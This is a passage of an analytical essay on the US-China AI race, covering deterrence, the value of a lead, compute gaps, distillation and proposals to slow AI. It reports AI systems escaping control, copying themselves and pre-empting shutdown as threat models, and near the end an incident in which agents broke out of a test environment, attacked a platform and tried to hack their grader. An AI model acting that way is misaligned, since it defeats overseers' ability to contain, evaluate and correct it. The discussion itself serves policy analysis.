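The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives. In her chapter of the same RAND collection as Fearon's, she argues that neither rival can tell how much progress the other has made or how it will react, so both may expect the worst. Her example is the early nuclear age, from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union understood each other poorly and had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. If this period has to happen, it might be better to get through it quickly.

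Kreps also hopes that AGI, once it arrived, would help governments avoid war. It could model how a blockade or sanctions would look to the other side, and rivals could compare forecasts without giving up control of their own systems. She admits that AI can make mistakes and that governments might trust it too much.

Kreps's argument about speed depends on how much hurrying would raise the yearly risk of war. She expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years. If the uncertainty created a 2% chance of war each year, the total chance would be 45% over 30 years and 26% over 15, so shortening the wait looks very worthwhile. But if hurrying doubled the yearly risk to 4%, the total over 15 years would be 46%, and the gain would disappear.

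Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, argues in the same collection that hurrying does increase the danger. AI companies once held back finished models for months, he writes, but outside testers now often get only days or weeks. He accepts that better testing methods may explain some of the change, but thinks competition explains some of it too.

Kreps's plan also needs openness, so that rivals can follow each other's progress through published tests and signs of how much computing power they are using. Yet she recognises that a state could be at a disadvantage if it opens up while its rival stays secret, and the temptation to stay secret grows in a close race. Her case for openness is stronger than her case for speed, because a slower race with the same openness would reduce much of the uncertainty she worries about.

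### Choices, accidents and loss of control

Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers in an AI race. A country could lose the race, the race could start a war, or people could lose control of AI altogether. Deterrence can help with the first, because a secure nuclear force gives some protection even to a country that has fallen behind. It can also help prevent deliberate war, though the threats it relies on may start an accidental one. It does very little to prevent people from losing control of AI.

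Deterrence works by changing what someone expects to gain from a choice. Khrushchev could compare what he might win in Berlin with what he might lose in Moscow. But nobody chose to send the fighters up from Volk Field, and no threat against the Soviet Union or the United States could have corrected the faulty wiring. Similarly, developers who lose control of an AI by mistake haven't decided that the benefits are worth losing control, because they expected the AI to work.

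Once a government has lost control of an AI, there may be nobody left to threaten. The government can't order the AI to stop, and the AI has no cities to lose. A threat to shut it down might work, if that would prevent it from achieving its goals. But Rendall and colleagues warn that it could copy itself to other computers, and that an AI which expected people to shut it down might have reason to act first. Nuclear deterrence is stable because each side can wait, but waiting would be dangerous for people who thought an AI was about to outgrow their control.

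A threat can still affect the earlier decision to start a risky project. This is the best argument for mutual sabotage, because a reckless project would be a reason to act even if its owner had no plans for conquest. But the argument depends on governments recognising recklessness. In the 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, while the majority were less worried. A government that agrees with the majority will see a rival's threat as an excuse to hold its own work back.

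Governments may also knowingly accept a risk. Before the first atomic test, Compton was willing to accept at most about a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that in an AI race, officials could accept a more than 10% risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind. Threats of sabotage could make this worse, because a government that expects an attack on its project has a reason to finish quickly and in secret, which leaves less time for testing and fewer outsiders to notice a mistake.

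## What does a country gain by being first?

An official who would rather risk losing control of AI than fall behind must accept premise 6, that coming second is ruinous. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic defended this premise in 2024. They also worry about loss of control, and think a lead would help with that too.

### The case for a lead

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his long essay *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would mean billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compared this to the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and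 50,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give a country a similarly decisive strategic advantage, even over a nuclear power. If AI began improving itself very quickly, a lead of a few months might be enough.

Aschenbrenner also thinks a lead makes AI safer. A country that is two years ahead could, for example, stop for six months at the most dangerous stage to check that it can control its systems, while a country two months ahead would have to rush. He considers a safety treaty with China fanciful, because a government that secretly broke it could gain an overwhelming advantage within months. He thinks nuclear arms control was stable in the 1980s because both sides kept thousands of warheads and neither could gain much by cheating. He would offer China a deal only once it was clear that the United States would win. China would accept safety rules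 and limits on the spread of superintelligence in return for a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference.

Amodei set out a related plan in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Corr (2025) quotes at length in *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China*. A coalition of democracies would get ahead by expanding quickly and denying its rivals advanced chips and the machines that make them. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to any country that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. Its worst adversaries would eventually be isolated and better off accepting the same terms.

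Amodei has since become more cautious about speed. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he still wanted democracies to outclass autocracies militarily. In May, Anthropic wrote that democracies must lead in AI. According to gu-log (2026), the company thought democracies could be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028 if they quickly closed loopholes in chip controls and made their models harder to copy. But in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called for slower progress to gain an extra year or two for safety work without giving up the American lead.

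The Trump administration's National Security Strategy is closer to Aschenbrenner's view. According to CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, it declares that AI "will decide the future of military power". But the government has loosened export controls that Aschenbrenner expected it to tighten, according to Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*. Dubach finds that Aschenbrenner's forecasts have been more accurate on computing and energy than on politics.

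### A dictatorship that might never end

Dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. The coup against Gorbachev in August 1991 failed partly because special forces wouldn't storm the Russian parliament. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both fear that AI could remove this limit on a ruler's power. Robots could replace soldiers and police, and AI could read everyone's messages for signs of disloyalty. If no foreign power were strong enough to interfere, such a government might last indefinitely.

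The possibility of a worldwide dictatorship is the best reason to think that coming second could be ruinous. Countries have recovered from terrible defeats, as Germany and Japan did after 1945, but nobody could recover from a worldwide dictatorship that had made rebellion impossible.

An American lead would do much less about repression inside China, because the Chinese government could use AI against its own citizens without being ahead of anyone. Amodei acknowledges that even if several powers had equally good AI, each could still repress its own people and be very hard to overthrow. To prevent that, the United States would have to use its lead to change how China is governed. Corr hopes it will do this by offering China the benefits of AI if China stops threatening its neighbours, and then using AI to defeat Chinese censorship so that Chinese citizens can win democratic reforms.

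China's leaders would presumably see this as a plan to remove them from power. The more ambitious the coalition's aims, the more these leaders stand to lose by coming second, and the more reason they have to race. Aschenbrenner's promise of non-interference would give them less reason to race, but it would also leave the Chinese government free to repress its own people.

### From better AI to a stronger army

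The coalition that defeated Iraq had spent years building stealth aircraft and guided bombs, and it took more than five months to assemble its forces in the Gulf. A country with superintelligence would also have to turn its designs into weapons.

Aschenbrenner estimates that a century's progress could happen in a decade, which would make each month of lead worth about ten months of ordinary military progress. At that rate, a gap like the one in the Gulf War would require a lead of two to three years. A nine-month lead would be worth seven and a half years, a serious but much smaller advantage.

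Slow production could cancel even that. Suppose the leader has a design nine months before its rival but needs 18 months to mass-produce the weapon, while the rival needs only nine. Both armies would then get it at the same time. The rival might well build faster, since Aschenbrenner himself points out that in ten years China built about as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total.

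He expects robots to overcome this problem by building more robots and factories, until the economy grows by tens of percent a year. But that takes time too. If the leader's economy grew by 30% a year and the rival's by 5%, the leader's economy would grow by 24% relative to the rival's in the first year and 53% over two years. An eightfold relative gain would take about ten years. An early advantage is more plausible in hacking, which wouldn't need factories.

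In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks why people treat AI models as decisive when wars also depend on manufacturing, energy, logistics and allies. He adds that if AI became powerful enough to make all of those unimportant, it is not obvious that the United States would still control it. Katzke and Futerman raised a similar worry.

Rivals would also look for countermeasures. Amodei replies that defences against AI drones and cyberattacks will only work if the defender has comparably powerful AI. He also trusts nuclear deterrence less than Fearon does, because AI might be used to manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or to attack the satellites that detect launches. A country could even fall to surveillance and propaganda without a nuclear response making sense at any point. Amodei isn't sure any of this is possible, but thinks the stakes are too high to assume it isn't.

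His reply about countermeasures depends on how close two countries' AI must be to count as comparable. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI advancing through numbered levels of capability. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but it is much less clear that it would dominate one at level 29. A country a few months behind might therefore be able to defend itself.

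How far ahead a lead of a few months puts a country depends on the speed of progress. A six-month lead makes a country's AI about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. The possibility of such fast progress is the strongest argument that a short lead could be decisive, and Amodei relies on it when he warns of a "runaway advantage". But progress at that speed would also leave very little time for safety work, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a country has a decisive advantage only if it still controls its AI.

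### How long does a lead last?

A rival can steal AI much more easily than it can steal an air force. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five security levels, of which only the highest would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Most people who use the scale put AI companies at level 2 or 3. Aschenbrenner thinks someone could explain the key ideas behind a new model in an hour-long call, and that China could steal a finished model and use it to do AI research. A rival can also train its own model on a better model's answers, a method called distillation. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, concludes that the United States can't rely on its lead until its companies are much more secure.

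A country that steals a model still needs chips to run it. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. If both countries had equally good models, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers, in its economy or its armed forces. He considers this a bigger advantage than America's research lead of a few months, because China would need years to catch up in chips.

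The United States was the only country with the bomb from 1945 to 1949, but this lead achieved less than one might expect. During those years, the Soviet Union tightened its control over Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin, and the communists won most of China. The United States had only about 50 bombs in 1948, and its leaders had little wish to start another world war. Superintelligence might be different if it could disarm a rival without killing millions of people, because a government would be more willing to use it.

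### Inventing a technology and spreading it

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries rise more by spreading new technologies through their economies than by inventing them. Before 1914 German companies led the world in synthetic dyes and much of the rest of the chemical industry. The United States still became the strongest industrial power, partly because it trained large numbers of ordinary engineers who could introduce better machine tools in one industry after another. In the 1980s Japan pulled ahead in consumer electronics and memory chips, but American businesses made wider use of computers.

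Ding and Allan Dafoe have applied this idea to war, using the history of electricity. According to *Against racing to AGI*, they think it rather unlikely that countries can quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance.

If Ding is right, a country could slow its most advanced research and lose little, as long as its businesses kept finding uses for the AI they already had. Lonergan and Jensen make a compatible argument in CSIS's paper. They would focus on domestic investment and reliable access to foreign supplies, since China controls 98% of the world's gallium and processes 90% of its rare earths. They think an AI-powered China would matter to American security only if the gap became large enough to threaten the United States itself, and that nuclear deterrence keeps the country secure.

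Ding's evidence applies better to AI that helps people work than to superintelligence. New technologies spread slowly in the past because many people had to learn how to use them. AI that could do an engineer's job might make a shortage of engineers irrelevant. And the atomic bomb changed the balance of power without spreading through the economy. So the history is good evidence against panicking over a rival's slightly better model, but weak evidence about what would happen if AI could suddenly replace most skilled workers.

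### Spending a lead on safety

Suppose a country needs six months of extra safety work before it can build superintelligence responsibly. With a nine-month lead, it can do the work and still be three months ahead, but with a two-month lead, it will be four months behind by the time it finishes.

The answer changes if the rival slows down too. *America First*, a newsletter post, suggests this could happen without an agreement, because foreign developers may depend on copying the models that American companies release. Its evidence is thin. The table shows how much of the lead would remain after six months of safety work.

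| Lead at the start | Rival keeps its full speed | Rival slows to half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 18 months | 21 months |
| 9 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| 2 months | 4 months behind | 1 month behind |

The leading country could use its lead to be careful or to try to dominate its rival, but it would need a much longer lead to do both. If it used six months of a nine-month lead to be careful, the remaining three would be worth two and a half years of military progress by Aschenbrenner's estimate, far less than the coalition's advantage over Iraq.

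It also matters whether the lead belongs to a country or to a single company. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing in November 2026 that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A company two months ahead of its nearest American competitor can't safely pause for six months, even if the United States is nine months ahead of China. The country can use its lead to slow down only if its companies slow down together.

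Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Six weeks is 12% to 23% of a lead of six to twelve months. An actual delay is better evidence than a promise, but six weeks is far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei wants for safety. If China didn't slow down, that extra time would use up the whole lead. To cover it, the lead would first have to grow to the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hoped for, and even then there might be nothing left.

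Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, longer than any realistic lead. He would pause as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

The leading country also would not know exactly how far ahead it was. The American government badly misjudged the number of Soviet missiles, and AI progress is harder to measure. If a lead is equally likely to be 4, 9 or 14 months, a six-month delay has a one-in-three chance of losing it. A government terrified of coming second might not take that chance, even though the average lead is nine months.

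Roussel and colleagues found that a follower often has reason to race while the leader pauses, so the rival probably wouldn't wait. Aschenbrenner's answer is to offer China a deal once it can no longer win. But a country strong enough to force such a deal on China could also break it later, and a rival that expects this might attack while it still can.

His precedent is the system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons, in which the United States offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology. That worked with many countries that didn't have the bomb, but not with the main rival, the Soviet Union. It rejected the Baruch Plan when the United States was the only country with the bomb, and it had thousands of warheads by the time it helped sponsor the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

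### The argument against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that AGI would give its owner a decisive advantage, but argue that racing to build it would still be a mistake. They fear that AI could escape control, that a small group could misuse it, that a rival could start a war to stop it, that many smaller shocks could add up to a collapse, and that people could gradually hand over power to AI without meaning to. Reliable, obedient AI would remove only the danger of escape. The other dangers require laws, agreements and institutions, which take time however clever the AI is.

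They also think racing makes safety research less useful. A test that shows a model is dangerous doesn't help if competition keeps the developer from stopping. If progress is twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it.

They then make three changes to the payoffs of a race. At first, racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, a mutual race 2 and holding back alone 0, which is a prisoner's dilemma. They lower the payoff of a mutual race to 1 because of the added dangers, and the payoff of racing alone to 3 because the winner might not dominate. Finally, they raise the payoff of mutual restraint to 5 to reflect the benefits of working together, such as shared safety research, and the game becomes a trust dilemma.

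Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to focus on the order of these numbers, not their size, but most of the argument depends on the last change. Before that change, racing alone and mutual restraint are both worth 3, and racing is better if the rival races, so a state with any doubt about its rival should still race. Once mutual restraint is worth 5, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. They therefore need to show that rivals can cooperate, as well as that the prize may be smaller than it looks. They take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless, a case they consider unrealistic.

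The best reply is that a country can try to stay ahead without going as fast as it can. It can protect its models from theft, keep advanced chips from its rival and build more data centres, while slowing the most dangerous research. This is roughly Amodei's position in 2026. It avoids much of the harm that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe, and it provides some protection against a lasting dictatorship if cooperation fails. But it still gives China reason to fear an American victory. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that the coalition strategy is against America's own security interests.

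### Power inside the winning country

Aschenbrenner's fear of a robot army that obeys one leader applies to democracies as well as to China, because democracies also depend on officials and soldiers who can refuse an illegal order. He hopes that America's constitutional traditions will hold, but a president with such an army wouldn't need many people to cooperate. Current Affairs objected to Amodei's plan for this reason, arguing that it would give terrible power to a government already abusing its military strength.

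Amodei shares some of this concern. He lists democracies and AI companies among the possible threats, though he ranks the Chinese government first. As an example of a gap in American law, he says the government could probably record every conversation in a public place without violating the constitution. Until now nobody could have listened to them all, but AI could sort through them and work out who was disloyal. He wants to ban mass surveillance and propaganda at home, and to prevent a handful of people from running a drone army alone.

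These safeguards affect how much a country gains by winning. Suppose racing raises the American chance of being first by 20 percentage points, and being first has a 50% chance of being decisive. Suppose also that decisive power would lead to a lasting dictatorship 80% of the time if China had it and 20% of the time if the United States did. Racing would then lower the risk of such a dictatorship by 20 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 6 percentage points. For someone who thinks loss of control would be equally bad, racing is worthwhile only if it raises the risk of losing control by less than 6 points. If the chance of dictatorship under American power were 40% instead of 20%, the gain would fall to 4 points. These numbers are invented, but they show why Americans who want to win the race should care about limits on their own government. A race makes such limits harder to enforce, because it gives the government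 and the companies a reason to work quickly and in secret.

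## Are the United States and China racing towards the same goal?

American politicians mostly describe AI as a race that one country will win. Chinese officials talk more about using AI in factories, hospitals and offices. The difference matters for premise 5, that the rival will not stop, because China could refuse to slow down without trying to be first to superintelligence.

### What do American leaders want to win?

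In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. A race to build AGI would have a definite endpoint. The White House set a vaguer goal in July 2025 in its AI plan, *Winning the Race*, which predicted that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits (quoted in Arbel and Tokson). A country could have the largest ecosystem by selling the most chips and software, even if nobody ever built superintelligence.

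Amodei's call for slower progress in September 2026 led politicians to say what they thought the United States would lose by slowing down. President Trump said the next day that he wanted to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI wins". He also blamed unnamed "negative forces" for warning of things he said won't happen (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Two days later Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, ruled out a moratorium because "we will lose our edge to China", but added that companies could choose to slow down themselves (Reuters, 2026, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*).

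Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had gone further the week before, saying that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away in AI (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). Yet on the day Johnson spoke, Bessent urged Congress to support more American open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). That makes sense if the goal is worldwide use of American technology, but much less sense if it is a superintelligence that nobody else has, since China could download the models too.

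"Superintelligence" has become the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Officials' use of the word therefore doesn't settle which goal they mean. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has been clearer about speed than about the goal. When he ordered the armed forces to adopt more AI, he said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment means that an AI's goals don't quite match people's intentions.

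### What does China want?

In 2017 the Chinese government set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. More recently, it has set targets for the use of AI. Under its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025, it wants adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. In April 2025, Xi Jinping had told the Politburo to concentrate on applications and warned of unprecedented risks.

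In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes a Chinese strategy of "fast follow". China accepts that its models will be a year or two behind America's while it catches up in chips, which it expects to take about ten years. Meanwhile, it puts its slightly weaker AI into robots, drones and factories faster than the United States can. Alexander infers that Chinese leaders don't really believe in superintelligence, because if they did, a lag of one or two years would terrify them. He relies partly on private conversations, so others can't easily check this.

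Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. Alexander makes an exception for Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, and Alibaba has a roadmap to superintelligence, but the $53 billion behind it is spread over three years. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has cost about $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, and Alexander sees no Chinese equivalent. If the Chinese government expected the first superintelligence to be decisive, it would presumably spend more, although American export controls limit how many advanced chips it could buy.

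This doesn't mean China is willing to slow down. Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, compares the United States to a sprinter and China to a marathon runner. He thinks Beijing takes many dangers of AI more seriously than Washington does, including job losses, cyberattacks and political instability. But self-improving AI doesn't appear imminent in China, so Chinese leaders think Americans who fear losing control of such a system should be the ones to slow down.

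Chinese commentators also suspect that Americans who talk about slowing down want to hold China back. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes several of them in the Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party. The industry analyst Ma Jihua told Qi that leaders who find it hard to stay ahead want everyone else to slow down, and predicted that no company would do so. He was wrong about at least one, because Anthropic delayed its next training run less than three months later. But his suspicion has some basis, since Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants any slowdown to preserve the American lead and wants tighter chip controls on China.

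*US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) quotes Xin Qiang of Fudan University warning against using AI rules to lock in existing advantages. The Baruch Plan met much the same objection in 1946. China might therefore reject an American proposal for restraint even if it had no interest in superintelligence.

### How big is the gap?

The two countries' best models are close in performance. Qi cites a gap of 2.7% from Stanford University's AI Index for 2026. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3% in October and called that the lowest on record. But the law professor Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, had already reported a fall from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so 3% can't be the lowest on every measure.

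Percentages like these are hard to interpret. If the best score on a test rises by 6% a year, a gap of 3% equals six months of progress. If the score rises by only 3% a year because models have nearly solved the test, the same gap equals a year. Estimates in months are more useful, though no more precise. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts the American lead at three to six months before November 2026, and expects new American restrictions to extend it to nine. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper limit.

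The gap in computing power is much larger. The research group Epoch AI measures it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (first shipped in 2022) that would provide the same computing power on paper. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to compare Horinger with Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) estimates computing power for whole countries, and Epoch AI has compared the chips that Huawei and Nvidia will produce in 2026.

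| Comparison | China | United States | American advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger and Colossus 2, late 2026 | 81,000 H100-equivalents | About 1.2 million | About 14 times |
| Share of the world's AI computing power, 2025 | 15% | 70% | About 5 times |
| Output of Huawei and Nvidia, 2026 | 880,000 H100-equivalents | 23 million | About 25 times |

Horinger had 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to have 141,000 in early 2028. That would still be only about 12% of what Colossus 2 has now.

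The last row of the table overstates the gap between the countries, because Nvidia sells chips all over the world and China has chipmakers besides Huawei. Chinese companies have also used smuggled Nvidia chips and rented others in data centres abroad. But Huawei won't catch up soon, because it can't get enough high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China could supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

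Huawei's chips are more competitive for running AI than for training it. When a model writes an answer, how fast the chip reads its memory often matters more than how fast it does arithmetic. Epoch AI thinks that if one version of Huawei's newest chip costs about $20,000, it may match Nvidia's on memory speed per dollar. That would help China in a race to deploy AI, although Huawei will probably make only about 320,000 of these chips in 2026.

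Alexander estimates that having ten times as much computing power gives a lead of one to two years. Since Chinese models have been only a few months behind, Chinese developers have evidently made up some of the difference in other ways.

### Distillation

One way is distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) cites a November 2024 paper in which researchers in Shanghai described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. They translated these with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer said that an American model has to answer a difficult question only once, and a Chinese team can then keep using the answer. Chinese military researchers have also used distillation, according to AsiaOne's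 *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

Distillation isn't illegal and is common elsewhere, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models. According to Arbel and Tokson, Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported.

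American officials had raised the issue with Chinese regulators at a meeting in Chengdu in July. The regulators defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm promises.

People disagree about how much distillation has narrowed the gap. AsiaOne quotes an American official who said Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers replied that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had mattered too. Both sides have reasons to exaggerate, since American officials want to justify tighter restrictions and Chinese developers want credit for their own work.

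The new restrictions might have helped to show whether distillation was important, because Chinese models should fall further behind if it was and American companies manage to stop it. But Parekh writes that the American government and AI companies moved against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation in the same month. If the gap now widens, it will be hard to tell which of the three mattered most.

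Distillation suits a follower more than a country trying to be first. A student model can't reproduce all the abilities of the leading model it learns from, and the Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on the method could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. A company that wanted to build the first superintelligence would eventually have to make breakthroughs of its own.

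### Is the race an American story?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of an AI race comes mainly from American actors and doesn't match what China is doing. American companies have found the story useful. Abiri quotes a submission to the US government in which OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". In 2025 technology lobbyists told Congress that a ten-year ban on state AI laws would help the United States beat China. A company that wants less regulation gains from this argument whether or not it is true, much as the Air Force gained from claims of a missile gap.

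But a self-serving claim can still be correct. OpenAI's date of 2030 matches the one in China's 2017 plan. Abiri, who strongly criticizes the race story, writes that officials and companies in both countries use it to argue against regulation. Alexander also mentions a debate in China over whether the country can put safety first without losing to the United States.

Public statements are limited evidence of a country's goals. Khrushchev boasted about missiles he didn't have, and the Soviet Union later ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing a treaty that banned such weapons. If China had a secret project to build superintelligence, its officials would probably still talk about using AI in factories and hospitals.

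Ó hÉigeartaigh seems to be right about superintelligence but less so about AI in general. The Chinese government openly wants to lead the world in AI, and it wants to stop relying on American suppliers. There is much less evidence that it is racing to build a system that would give it power over everyone else.

### Chip rules that fit neither story

If American leaders consistently believed that the first superintelligence would decide the future, they wouldn't sell China the chips to build it. Yet in 2025 the government banned and then licensed the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. In December it agreed to allow sales of the more powerful H200. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. On 16 November 2026, two days before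 a summit in Shenzhen, Washington again announced tighter chip restrictions.

Some people who opposed AI safety regulation have also worked to weaken controls on chip exports to China. Alexander gives the example of David Sacks, who did both as a White House adviser. Alexander cites an estimate that large chip sales could shrink the American advantage in computing power from more than tenfold to about twofold, a far bigger change than any safety law then under discussion would cause. Supporters of exports answer that sales keep China dependent on American technology. Alexander doubts this, because China has repeatedly bought foreign technology and then learned to make its own.

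China's behaviour fits the idea of a desperate race just as poorly. According to GuruFocus' *China's AI Gambit*, Beijing advised Chinese companies in 2025 to avoid the H20 and another Nvidia chip, even though Nvidia had licences to sell the H20. A government racing to superintelligence would probably have taken every chip it could get. But the advice doesn't fit ordinary commercial competition either, since it left Chinese companies with worse chips.

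Both governments' actions are easier to explain if each has several goals. Selling chips makes money for Nvidia and helps the United States win the contest for the largest "ecosystem", but it hurts the United States in a race to superintelligence. China gave up some speed to become more self-reliant. That looks like preparation for a long competition, in which being cut off by a rival is a bigger danger than finishing a few months late.

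### How belief in a race can produce one

Arbel and Tokson warned that talk of a race could create one, and export controls on chips show how this could happen. American officials restrict chip exports because they think China is racing, China responds by spending more on its own chip industry, and the officials then treat that spending as proof that they were right.

Suppose an American official thinks there is a 30% chance that China is racing to superintelligence. China would be 95% likely to build up its chip industry if it were racing, and 90% likely to do so even if it weren't, because the export controls would give it little choice. The build-up is then very weak evidence of racing, and should raise the official's estimate only to 31%. But an official who forgets about the effect of the controls might think that a China that wasn't racing would be only 30% likely to build up its chip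 industry, and would then raise the estimate to 58%.

These numbers are invented, but the mistake could change a decision. In the trust dilemma described earlier, where racing alone is worth 2, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is more than 50%. The first official puts that chance at 69% and would hold back, while the second puts it at 42% and would race. China would then have a good reason to race as well.

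The United States and China disagree about Taiwan, trade and human rights, and would compete in military AI even with perfect information, so misunderstanding can't explain the whole rivalry. But clearer information could prevent a race that neither wanted.

### What evidence would settle it?

A country trying to reach superintelligence first should behave differently from one that mainly wants to use AI widely.

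| Evidence | Race to superintelligence | Contest over deployment | China so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models | Companies keep them secret | Companies spread them widely and cheaply | Companies have released many strong models for anyone to download |
| Chips | The country buys all it can | It may wait for its own | Government advised against some Nvidia chips |
| Computing power | Mostly trains new models and automates AI research | Mostly runs existing models for users | Horinger has servers suited to both |
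| Government targets | A date for AGI | Rates of adoption | Rates of adoption |

The free models are probably the best evidence that China isn't racing to superintelligence. Qi quotes JPMorgan's judgement that several Chinese models released in the summer of 2026 came close to the best American ones. A government that thought a small lead could decide the future would hardly let its companies give away their best work. However, companies that are behind also have a commercial reason to release free models, which attract users and take business from the leader. It would be more worrying if Chinese companies stopped publishing models as they caught up, or if the government combined their researchers in one secret project.

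By the same tests, leading American AI companies look much more like racers. They keep their strongest models closed, and several openly say they are trying to build superintelligence. The American government looks less consistent, since it talks about winning but has also promoted chip exports and open-source models.

The most direct evidence of China's goal would be how it uses its computing power, but satellite images can't show whether a data centre is running a shopping assistant or training a new model.

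China's goal could also change. A government that doesn't believe in superintelligence can tolerate being a year behind American models. If those models visibly began to improve themselves, Chinese leaders might decide that they could no longer accept that gap and join a race to superintelligence that had until then been mostly an American idea.

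## What would slowing AI cost, and what would it buy?

American companies are closest to building AI that improves itself, so nearly every proposal for slowing AI starts with them. The proposals range from an outright ban to a delay of a few weeks.

### A ban or a slower pace

The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 goes furthest. It calls for a moratorium on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Its signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser. The statement is only about 30 words long and does not specify who would enforce the ban or which systems it would cover.

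In July 2026, 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies signed a more modest request, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal tools for slowing AI, though they didn't yet ask anyone to use them, because no company or country wanted to slow down alone.

Amodei took up their phrase in September. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a contained test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents also tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12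 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

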